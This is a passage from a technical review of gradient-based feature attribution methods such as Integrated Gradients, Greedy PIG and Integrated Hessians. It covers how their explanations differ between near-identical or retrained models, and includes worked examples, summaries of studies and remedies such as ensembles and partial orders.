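An engineer who wants Guided IG's cleaner maps can still compare two models fairly by running the search on one, saving the path and using it for both. The path then doesn't depend on the second model, so close gradients along it again guarantee close attributions. For the two versions of $F$, the first model's path gives attributions of (0.100, 1.101) and (0.101, 1.100), and the second model's path gives (1.100, 0.101) and (1.101, 0.100). Either comparison correctly shows that the models are almost the same, although which feature gets the larger attribution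 still depends on the path.

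## Attribution applied repeatedly

Guided IG queries the model at every step but produces only one attribution for each input. Other procedures compute a complete attribution, use it to set up a new problem, and run attribution again. Whether a tiny difference between two models grows from round to round depends on what the procedure does with each result.

### Greedy PIG

Greedy PIG suits users who want a short list of features. *Greedy PIG* evaluates rankings with a form of insertion test, which measures how much of the model's output the top $k$ features preserve on their own. IG can do badly on this test when features are redundant. Suppose a feature worth 0.8 appears four times and IG gives each copy 0.2. A different feature worth 0.15 then misses the top four, although three of the four copies add nothing.

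The method works as follows:

1. Run IG from the baseline to the input.
2. Select the $z$ features with the largest attributions and record those attributions.
3. Set the selected features to their final values and leave them there.
4. Run IG again from this new baseline, so that only the remaining features move.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds.

Once Greedy PIG has fixed one copy, the other copies no longer affect the output, so they get zero and the method next selects a feature that isn't a copy. The paper's proof uses the maximum of the copies, which puts IG's path along a kink, where how IG splits the attribution depends on the software. But the same thing happens with the smooth function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which is 1 if either feature is on. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives each feature 1/2. If Greedy PIG selects the first feature, the output is 1 whatever the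 second feature's value, so the second gets 0.

Those attributions add up to 1/2, although the output rises by 1, so Greedy PIG doesn't satisfy completeness. For $x_1x_2$, the first feature selected gets 1/2 and the second gets 1, so the total is too high at 1.5. Each feature keeps the credit from the round that selected it, but later rounds use different paths.

The main experiment used 1,466 ImageNet photographs and the MobileNetV2 classifier. Greedy PIG ran for 100 rounds of 20 steps each, and IG ran once with 2,000 steps. In the insertion test, the network's confidence averaged 0.849 for Greedy PIG, 0.264 for IG and 0.262 for Guided IG. The best of the other methods, which averages IG over noisy copies of the photograph, scored 0.443. As with SAMP, the search resembles the test, so the result mostly confirms that the search works.

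Other tests are more independent. In one, which used only 25 grids of four photographs, each method explained one of the four classes in a grid. Most of the top 15,000 values fell in the correct photograph 83% of the time for Greedy PIG and 66% for IG. In another, new networks learned to predict clicks on advertisements from the 30 features each method ranked highest. Their loss was 0.4508 with Greedy PIG's features and 0.4533 with IG's, a small difference.

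### How the first pick decides the rest

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two thermometers that nearly always agree, $x_3$ is humidity and $x_4$ is wind, and the model is

$$f = ax_1 + bx_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.4x_1x_3 + 0.4x_2x_4 .$$

The term $-x_1x_2$ removes most of the value of a second temperature reading. Model A has $a = 1.101$ and $b = 1.100$, and model B swaps them. The outputs differ by $0.001(x_1 - x_2)$. This difference is at most 0.001 in size when the features lie between 0 and 1, and it is zero when the thermometers agree.

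With every feature going from 0 to 1, IG gives (0.801, 0.800, 0.200, 0.200) for A and (0.800, 0.801, 0.200, 0.200) for B. Greedy PIG, selecting one feature per round, gives the following:

| Round | Model A selects | Model B selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $x_1$ (0.801) | $x_2$ (0.801) |
| 2 | $x_3$ (0.400) | $x_4$ (0.400) |
| 3 | $x_2$ (0.300) | $x_1$ (0.300) |
| 4 | $x_4$ (0.400) | $x_3$ (0.400) |

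In model A, fixing $x_1$ at 1 gives humidity its full 0.4, while wind still shares credit with $x_2$. In model B it is the other way round. After two rounds, the lists for the two models have no feature in common, though both lists are good for both models. In model A, for instance, keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ gives an output of 1.501, and keeping $x_2$ and $x_4$ gives 1.500. A user who stops after two rounds could easily conclude that one model relies on humidity and the other on wind.

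Selecting two features per round removes the jump, because the method then selects both thermometers first for both models. But it brings back the redundancy the method was supposed to avoid. This matters for photographs, where ranking all 150,528 values in 100 rounds means selecting about 1,500 at a time.

Greedy PIG's rounds converge only in the sense that they stop when it runs out of features, after at most $\lceil n/z \rceil$ rounds. More integration steps make each round's attributions more accurate, but they don't change the order in this example, because the order comes from a real difference of 0.001 between the models. The result also depends on the baseline and on $z$. For weakly submodular functions, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least a constant fraction of the best possible score. *Greedy PIG* leaves open whether real networks meet such conditions, and even if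 they do, two very different feature lists could both achieve that fraction.

As with Guided IG, an engineer can compare the models fairly by using the same choices for both. With model A's order, model B's attributions are (0.800, 0.301, 0.400, 0.400), within 0.001 of model A's.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians applies IG to IG's own output to measure interactions. *Explaining Explanations*, which introduced the method, gives the example of "this movie was not bad". A language model correctly rated the sentence as positive, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", which a list of separate word scores cannot show.

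The method relies on the fact that an attribution is itself a function of the input. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$ at any input. Running IG on that function shows how much each feature contributed to the attribution. At (1, 1):

| | Due to $x_1$ | Due to $x_2$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

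The totals match because IG is complete on the second pass too. Feature $i$'s attribution is zero at the baseline, so row $i$ adds up to that feature's attribution at the input, and the rows together add up to the change in the model's output.

For two different features, the entry is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

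The product $\alpha\beta$ appears because the second pass moves the input to a point a fraction $\beta$ of the way from the baseline to its original position, and the first pass goes a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to that point. The entry that pairs a feature with itself has an extra term containing the first derivative.

Applying attribution a second time can reveal effects that the first pass misses. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one feature is on. At (1, 1), IG gives (0, 0), as if neither feature mattered. Integrated Hessians assigns each feature an interaction of 0.5 with itself and −0.5 with the other.

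### What the diagonal entries mean

*Explaining Explanations* calls a feature's entry with itself (on the diagonal) its main effect, the part that remains after subtracting its interactions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that a pure interaction such as $x_1x_2$ should have no main effects, yet half of its total is on the diagonal. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, make the same objection with $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. At (1, 1), the second feature gets a main effect of 4/9, although it has no effect when the first feature is zero.

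The objection to the name is valid, but the numbers correctly measure something else. The attribution of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ depends on the value of $x_1$, and the diagonal entry measures that dependence.

Baniecki and colleagues separate the two effects by holding a feature at its input value and switching the others on. In their example, IG gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 when $x_2$ is off and 4/3 when it is on, so $x_2$ contributes 1/3 to the attribution of $x_1$. Similarly, $x_1$ contributes 2/3 to the attribution of $x_2$. The main effects are then 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the total is still 2. With more features, the method divides the change in a feature's attribution among the other features according to their Shapley values.

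Running IG more times also removes the unwanted main effects, though slowly. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) treat IG as an operation that can be repeated any number of times, and show that the order of the features doesn't matter and that the sums always recover the earlier passes. By the monomial rule, each pass multiplies a term's credit by a feature's share of the exponents. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, after $k$ passes the entry that uses only $x_2$ is $(2/3)^k$, which shrinks to 0, and the entry that uses only $x_1$ is $1 + (1/3)^k$, which approaches 1. For polynomials, such entries always converge to the effect of switching on that feature alone. But the number of entries grows as $n^k$, and there is no natural number of passes at which to stop, though Integrated Hessians uses two.

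### Equivalent models under a second pass

If two smooth models are functionally equivalent, the first pass gives them the same attributions at every input. The second pass then works on identical functions, so it must give identical results, and so must every later pass. The baseline is the only starting point that affects the results.

Models that are merely close are less safe than they were with IG, because the second pass depends on second derivatives. Consider adding this to a model:

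$$h(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(n(x_1 - x_2)\big)}{n^{1.5}} .$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, it changes the output by at most 0.000002 and either slope by at most 0.01, and it doesn't change IG's attributions at (1, 1). But it adds 25 to each diagonal entry of Integrated Hessians and subtracts 25 from each off-diagonal entry.

ReLU networks cause a different problem, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The formula gives no interaction and a total of only 0.31. Running IG directly on the first-pass attributions gives 0.327 for each diagonal entry and 0.173 for each off-diagonal entry, and the four entries add up to 1, as they should. The second pass is therefore sound here, and the formula fails because it leaves out the kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

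To fix this, *Explaining Explanations* replaces every ReLU with softplus before applying the formula, without retraining the network. In this example, the results approach 0.327 and 0.173 as the softplus curve gets sharper. However, two ReLU networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after the replacement, so their interactions can differ too. Sharper curves usually reduce the difference but make the integral harder to compute. For a network with one layer, the paper's bound on the number of points needed to approximate the integral grows with the square of the sharpness. In practice, fewer than 300 points were generally enough to satisfy completeness approximately.

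### Iterated Integrated Attributions

Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) integrates through the network's inner layers as well as its input. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) developed it for image classifiers in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*. In the two-integral version for convolutional networks, the method makes ten blends of the photograph and a reference image. For each blend, it computes the channels of the last convolutional layer, each of which is a coarse grid of activations. It then makes ten blends between each channel's lowest value and its actual values. At each of these 100 points, it multiplies the activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Finally, it multiplies by the activation's distance from the channel's minimum, averages the results, and stretches the grid to the size of the picture. Adding a third integral,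 over the preceding layer, raises the number of points to 1,000.

On ResNet101, the version with three integrals scored 48.5 on the insertion test, compared with 37.6 for IG. Most of the gain came from using the last layer's activations and slopes, not from the repetition. A version that used them but blended only the photograph scored 44.5, and adding the second integral raised this to 48.1.

The method is not implementation invariant. Suppose one channel responds to the left half of a picture and another to the right half, and both contribute equally to the output. Multiplying the first channel by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function and the product of activation and slope unchanged. But it also makes the distance from the minimum ten times as large, so the attributions in the left half of the map become ten times as large as those in the right. Layer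 IG avoids this because it multiplies the distance by the slope alone. The version for vision transformers blends attention weights instead, which don't change when a query and its key are rescaled to offset each other.

Barkan and colleagues checked that replacing trained weights with random ones changed the maps substantially. That test detects maps that don't depend on the network, but not maps that change when the network's function stays the same.

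The user fixes the number of integrals in IIA in advance, so the method doesn't repeat until its result stabilizes. Convergence means only that the nested sums become accurate as the number of blends grows. The result depends on the choice of layers but not on the order of summation. Using the second-to-last layer instead of the last one improved the deletion score from 12.8 to 10.3 (lower is better) but worsened the insertion score from 48.1 to 46.8.

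### A search that may not settle

*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) introduces I-GOS, which looks for a mask that hides a small, smooth part of a photograph and lowers the class score as much as possible. Each round runs IG from the current mask towards one that hides everything, usually with 20 steps, and uses the result to update the mask. The number of rounds is not fixed.

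The search converges if the mask stops changing. Qi and colleagues can't prove that it will, though they never saw the search diverge and usually ran it for only 10 to 20 rounds. They report that it sometimes stops at a local optimum. In general, it may not reach even a local optimum, because each round combines an integrated gradient for the class score with ordinary gradients for the mask's size and smoothness, and the two can cancel at a mask that isn't a minimum of any objective. Functionally equivalent models follow the same sequence of masks from the same start, apart from rounding and kinks, but two nearly identical models are not guaranteed to finish at similar masks.

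## Retrained models with equal accuracy

Two equally accurate models usually come from training the same network twice. The runs start from different random weights and process the data in a different order, so they may learn different functions. Equal accuracy is the loosest of the five meanings of "equivalent", so few theoretical guarantees apply and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

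### Guessing which model an explanation came from

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained several kinds of network to read handwritten digits and one, DenseNet-121, to spot edema (excess fluid) on chest X-rays. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the order of the training data or the rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They then computed SHAP and IG attributions for the test images and trained a logistic regression to guess which of two models an attribution came from. If it guesses correctly a fraction $p$ of the time, the consistency of the pair is

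$$C = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5| .$$

A consistency of 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means that it is always right. For SHAP values from small digit networks that differed only in their seed, it was right about 97.5% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.05. The averages over all pairs were as follows:

| Model | Images | SHAP | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 0.07 | 0 |
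| ResNet18 | Digits | 0 | not tested |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Three DenseNet-121s combined | Chest X-rays | 0.34 | not tested |
| Support vector machine | Digits | 0.94 | not tested |

Watson and colleagues contrast a score of 33% for deep networks with 94% for kernel methods, such as the support vector machine. But the two scores come from different datasets, the 33% from SHAP on X-rays and the 94% from digits. On digits, single networks scored between 0 and 7%.

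These scores don't show how large the differences between attributions are. If a feature always lies 1 above its baseline and two linear models give it weights of 1.00 and 1.01, the attributions differ by 1%, yet a classifier can tell them apart every time, so the consistency is 0. The score can also be perfect when two models attribute their outputs to different features. This happens with the two thermometers that always agree if the baseline is the average temperature and the readings are spread evenly above and below it. The model $x_1$ gives attributions of the form $(t, 0)$ and the model $x_2$ gives $(0, t)$. Both sets average to (0, 0), so the best logistic regression gives its inputs zero weight and performs at chance, which makes the consistency 1.

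The support vector machine scores high, probably because its training problem is convex. Runs on the same data therefore end at essentially the same function, and equal functions get equal attributions.

Watson and colleagues suggest that IG scored lower than SHAP because it is calculated from the network's weights. But IG is implementation invariant, so the weights affect it only through the function they compute. A more likely reason is that SHAP relies on random sampling, which obscures the differences between models and makes the classifier's task harder.

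### How many top features survive retraining

The share of top-ranked features that two models have in common is easier to interpret. Black and colleagues, whose theorem on arbitrary gradients concerns models that predict identical labels, also measured this overlap in trained networks. For each tabular dataset, they used plain gradients to rank the features in 24 networks and counted how many of the top five each pair of networks shared. For comparison, they also measured the overlap between the top five features for two different records in the same network.

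| Dataset | One network, two records | New seed, same record | One training record removed, same record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Two networks trained with different seeds shared between one and two of their top five features on German Credit, and about four on Adult. On the seizure data, two networks' explanations of the same recording were no more alike than one network's explanations of two unrelated recordings. Removing a single training record while keeping the seed changed the explanations less on every dataset, but on German Credit it still replaced about half of the top five.

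Some of this disagreement is expected because the comparison includes networks that gave the same record different labels. On German Credit, 57% of the test records received conflicting labels from at least two networks.

### Initialization, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing attributions only where both models predicted the same class. To separate the sources of randomness, they trained four pools of 100 networks for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, or 8,000 networks in total. They varied only the starting weights in the first pool, only the order of the training examples in the second, only dropout's random choices in the third, and all three in the fourth.

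Three of the datasets were tables of features from spoken letters, scanned digits and artificial waveforms, for which they used a network with two hidden layers. The other two were image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, for which they used the convolutional network ResNet-20. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best, trying ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then explained each network's predictions with plain gradients, IG, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. If $T$ and $T'$ are the top $k$ percent of features for two networks, the overlap is

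$$S_k = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T|} ,$$

with $k$ set to 5, 10, 20 or 25.

On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and varying everything at once gave similar results. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. IG and the other methods followed the same trends as plain gradients. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

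The thermometer model suggests why starting weights matter more than data order. Gradient descent keeps the difference between the two thermometers' weights at its initial value, whatever the order of the records. Real networks aren't this simple, but the training data also have little effect on many combinations of their weights.

Apicella and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the weaker effect on images, including the type of data and the design of the network, but note that their experiment can't separate these. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. The length of the list doesn't explain higher average agreement, because two random top-10% lists share a tenth of their entries on average, whatever their length.

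The training settings could also have contributed. Both kinds of network had the same penalty on large weights, but the learning rate was 100 times higher for images, so the penalty shrank weights much faster. In a linear model with these settings and a constant learning rate, about 98% of an initial difference between two duplicate features' weights would survive training on the spoken letters, but almost none would survive training on CIFAR-10 at the same batch size of 32.

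The number of networks with similar accuracy did not determine how much their explanations differed. Varying the starting weights spread the networks' accuracies more widely, which often left fewer of them within a given tolerance, yet their attributions agreed less. On images, the tolerance hardly affected how much the attributions overlapped, so restricting the comparison to the most accurate networks didn't bring their explanations closer.

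### Retrained language models

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each text classifier ten times with different random seeds, on tasks such as judging film reviews. On average, 40–60% of the most important words or other units differed between seeds. In one example, two networks classified a sentence correctly and with high confidence, but their attention weights highlighted completely different words. The study used attention weights, gradients and LIME, not IG, and its networks predate modern language models.

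Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested integrated gradients (IG) among other methods. They fine-tuned BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT with ten seeds each, on artificial sentences of 20 tokens with random labels. Since there was nothing to learn, an unbiased method should pick each position as the most important about equally often. Instead, the attributions showed biases that differed between models. In ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text, while IG was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

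They then counted how often each position ranked first over 1,000 test sentences and compared these distributions between seeds. The distances were small, but for every combination of model, method and dataset they were larger than random choices of position would produce (p < 0.05). So the seed systematically affects which positions rank first, even when the data contain no signal. The experiment doesn't show how much the attributions for a particular sentence differ between two seeds, or what happens when the models have learned something.

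Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. Few laboratories can afford to train a frontier model twice to compare explanations, so there is little direct evidence for models of that size.

### Crossing from one class of model to another

Equally accurate models can also be of different types. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets with three seeds each, for a total of 360 models. Average accuracy ranged from 79% for logistic regression to 83% for the best tree model. Thackshanaramana then compared SHAP rankings between pairs of models on the test records that all five models labeled the same way, about 68% of the total.

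Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 18% were below 0.3. In 76.8% of the pairs, the explanations differed in at least one of their top three features, which are the ones people look at first. On the Adult income data, explanations for the tree model XGBoost mostly featured marital status, relationship and occupation, whereas those for logistic regression featured education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore raise a concern about one model and not the other, even for people whom both models classified identically.

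A further comparison added neural networks:

| Pair | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that model class is the main cause of disagreement between explanations. That fits the results for linear and tree models, but the explanations for two neural networks disagreed almost as often as those for a linear model and a tree.

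The study's strongest evidence is a test in which explanations from XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed probably rebuilt the same model. If so, the test shows that identical models get the same explanation, but not that retraining leaves explanations unchanged. The study also used different SHAP software for the tree models and the logistic regression, one exact and one based on sampling, which may account for part of the gap.

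A logistic regression also can't represent an interaction between features. If a tree model has learned one, the two models are different functions, and a faithful attribution method should give them different attributions. Thackshanaramana argues that this difference persists however much data there is, which is plausible because more data wouldn't let the logistic regression represent the interaction.

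### Explainer noise and model noise

The explanations of two retrained models can also differ because the explanation method itself is random. SHAP replaces absent features with values from a sample of background records, and a new sample can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the two sources of noise on four tabular datasets. They either retrained the model with the explainer's settings fixed, or kept the model and drew a new background sample of 100 records for each run. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while drawing new background samples caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 records each).

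Explainer noise was sometimes large enough to change the top-ranked feature. For one neural network on a large credit dataset, that feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between repeated SHAP runs, even though the overall distance between the attributions was small. For example, if the attributions (0.253, 0.251, 0.249, 0.247) are reversed, no entry changes by more than 0.006, but the rank correlation between the two lists is −1. Studies of retraining can therefore exaggerate a disagreement if they report only rankings, or hide one if they report only distances.

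More repeatable explanations can be less accurate. Replacing the sampled records with a few cluster averages made SHAP much more repeatable, but on the large credit dataset its results were, on average, three to eight times as far from the result with the full background data as those from random sampling.

IG with a fixed baseline and fixed steps has no sampling noise, so repeating it on one model gives the same answer apart from rounding. Expected Gradients, which draws random baselines, does need a check. If model noise has variance $\sigma_m^2$ and independent explainer noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the average squared difference in a feature's attribution is

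$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{two retrained models:}\quad & 2\sigma_m^2 + 2\sigma_e^2 \\
\text{two runs on one model:}\quad & 2\sigma_e^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second from the first isolates the effect of retraining. If the averages are 0.05 and 0.02, for example, retraining accounts for 0.03.

### Unreliable method or different models?

Some people conclude from these experiments that attribution methods are unreliable, since equally good models ought to have similar explanations. Others conclude that the models work differently and that the attributions reflect this. Watson and colleagues take the second view, partly because standard measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly with consistency.

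Implementation invariance gives a firmer argument for IG. If two models' IG attributions differ for the same input, baseline and path, the models must compute different functions, unless the difference comes from integration error or a path that runs along a kink. An engineer can check for both. The argument doesn't apply to LRP or Grad-CAM, which are not implementation invariant, or to a single run of sampled SHAP.

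Not every difference between models matters, however. The thermometer models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different functions, but the difference has no effect until one thermometer breaks. An engineer worried about faulty sensors needs to know which thermometer the model uses, so the attributions should differ for that purpose. A scientist who wants to know which thermometer predicts the weather learns only that the data can't settle the question. Both camps have a point, since IG can describe each model reliably without being a reliable guide to the world.

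Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) show in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that attributions can pick up a real difference between models. They trained a network to recognise blond hair from 4,975 photographs of blond women and 4,975 of men with other hair colours, plus only 25 of blond men and 25 of women who weren't blond. Because gender predicts hair colour almost perfectly in these photographs, the network is likely to use it as a shortcut. They trained a second network on more balanced photographs and a third to predict gender.

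For each network, they divided the heat maps into regions, ranked the regions in every photograph and took each region's median rank. They then correlated the biased network's ranking with the gender network's, after removing what both shared with the balanced network. The correlation was 0.96 for one common design. It fell, and eventually turned negative, as they added more photographs that broke the link between hair and gender. The correlation was stable across training seeds, which suggests that pooling many attributions can reveal a lasting difference even when individual heat maps vary. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, so the evidence for path methods is indirect.

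### Averaging over many models

If the goal is an explanation that doesn't depend on one lucky seed, the obvious remedy is to train many models and average them. IG makes this simple because it is linear. For $M$ models with the same baseline and path,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f_m\right) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \mathrm{IG}_i(f_m) .$$

The average of the attributions is therefore exactly the attribution of the averaged output. If the $M$ training runs are independent and feature $i$'s attribution has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ between runs, the average has standard error $\sigma_i/\sqrt{M}$. As $M$ grows, the average converges to the expected attribution under that training procedure.

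The models' outputs have to be averaged on the same scale as the output being explained. Averaging the logits and then converting to a probability gives a different function from averaging the probabilities, and a majority vote has no useful gradient.

In the thermometer model, suppose both weights start at independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. Training preserves their difference and makes them add up to 1, so the first weight ends with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Averaging over an ensemble of 50 models reduces the standard error to 0.1, and larger ensembles converge to attributions of (0.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1). But if the first weight has an initial mean of 1 instead of 0, the attributions converge to (1, 0). The data are the same in both cases, so the limit depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

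In practice, averaging roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on Black and colleagues' main measures. Watson and colleagues saw almost no gain from combining three X-ray networks. The small gain is not very surprising, because averaging three models reduces random differences only by a factor of about 1.7, and Watson and colleagues' classifier can detect very small differences.

Madhyastha and Jain tried a version that needs only one training run. They updated a running average of the network's weights after every batch and started each new pass through the data from that average. This cut the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average, and they also report more stable interpretations. Since a network isn't a linear function of its weights, the identity above doesn't apply to this method.

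An ensemble's attributions explain the ensemble, so if a bank makes decisions with a single network, the average attributions over 50 other networks describe a model the bank doesn't use.

### Ensembles that can abstain

Black and colleagues' selective ensemble can also abstain from predicting. It consists of $n$ models trained with different seeds. It counts the models' votes for the two most popular labels and uses a binomial test to check whether the lead could be due to chance. The ensemble returns the winning label if the p-value is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.05, and abstains otherwise.

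With ten models and two labels, at least nine models must agree for the ensemble to return a label. With five models, the ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. For any input, the probability that the ensemble returns a label other than the one most training runs would choose is at most $\alpha$.

In the experiments, ensembles of ten or more models never gave conflicting labels on any test record. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of the German Credit records and on 1.4% to 3.6% of the records in each of the other six datasets.

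The guarantee covers only labels, so models that all agree on a label can still have different attributions. However, abstaining also tends to remove records with unstable explanations. Black and colleagues saw a marked benefit where the ensemble abstained often, as on German Credit.

### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Averaging attributions across models always produces a complete ranking, even when the models disagree on the order. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) shows this with five networks trained on a formula in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. At an input where the two features are equal, the averaged SHAP values were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. Four of the networks ranked $x_2$ higher, but the one that disagreed had the second-lowest error.

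Their remedy is to report a statement only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees with it. A feature stays in the explanation if its attribution has the same sign in all the models. Feature $j$ then ranks above feature $i$ only if

$$|\phi_i(f)| \le |\phi_j(f)| \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in the set.}$$

The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. For the five networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rank above $x_3$, but neither ranks above the other. A fourth feature, which has no effect in the formula, is left out of the order because the sign of its attribution differs between networks. Every ranking in the partial order also holds for the averaged model.

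Checking every model sounds impossible, but for linear regression there is a formula. An attribution is then a weighted sum of the model's coefficients, $a \cdot w$, and the models whose average squared error is at most $\epsilon$ form an ellipsoid around the best one, $w^*$. The lowest and highest possible attributions are

$$a \cdot w^* \;\pm\; \sqrt{(\epsilon - \epsilon^*)\; a^{\top} A^{-1} a} ,$$

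where $\epsilon^*$ is the best model's error and the matrix $A$ records how the features vary together in the data.

This quantifies the thermometer problem. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and both lie one unit above the baseline. The range for a single feature's attribution is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so at $r = 0.99$ it is about seven times as wide as for uncorrelated features. The range for their combined attribution is proportional to $\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$, so at the same correlation it is about 30% narrower. Good models can therefore disagree widely about each thermometer but agree closely about the pair, so it makes sense to report the pair as one item.

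In a test on house prices, Laberge and colleagues included models whose error was slightly above the minimum. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the best model's predicted price. The partial order left the garage out because some almost equally accurate models gave it an attribution of the opposite sign.

The method also covers kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not the full Rashomon set of a neural network. The user has to choose the tolerance. Raising it can only remove statements, and a very loose tolerance may leave none.

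### Reporting the spread

For neural networks, a more practical option is to report the variation along with the average. Apicella and colleagues recommend giving each attribution's standard deviation across models, or how often each feature appears among the top $k$ percent. They would treat inputs as uncertain when their attributions differ a lot between models.

Thackshanaramana proposes scoring each input by the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that give it the same label. When an input's score across four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the same 24 datasets, so they may not suit other datasets.

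The spread covers only models that the training procedure reaches. If both thermometer weights start at zero, every run ends at the same model and the reported spread is zero, although many other models fit the data equally well. Training several kinds of model, or starting from deliberately different weights, gives a better idea of how much models that fit the data equally well can differ.
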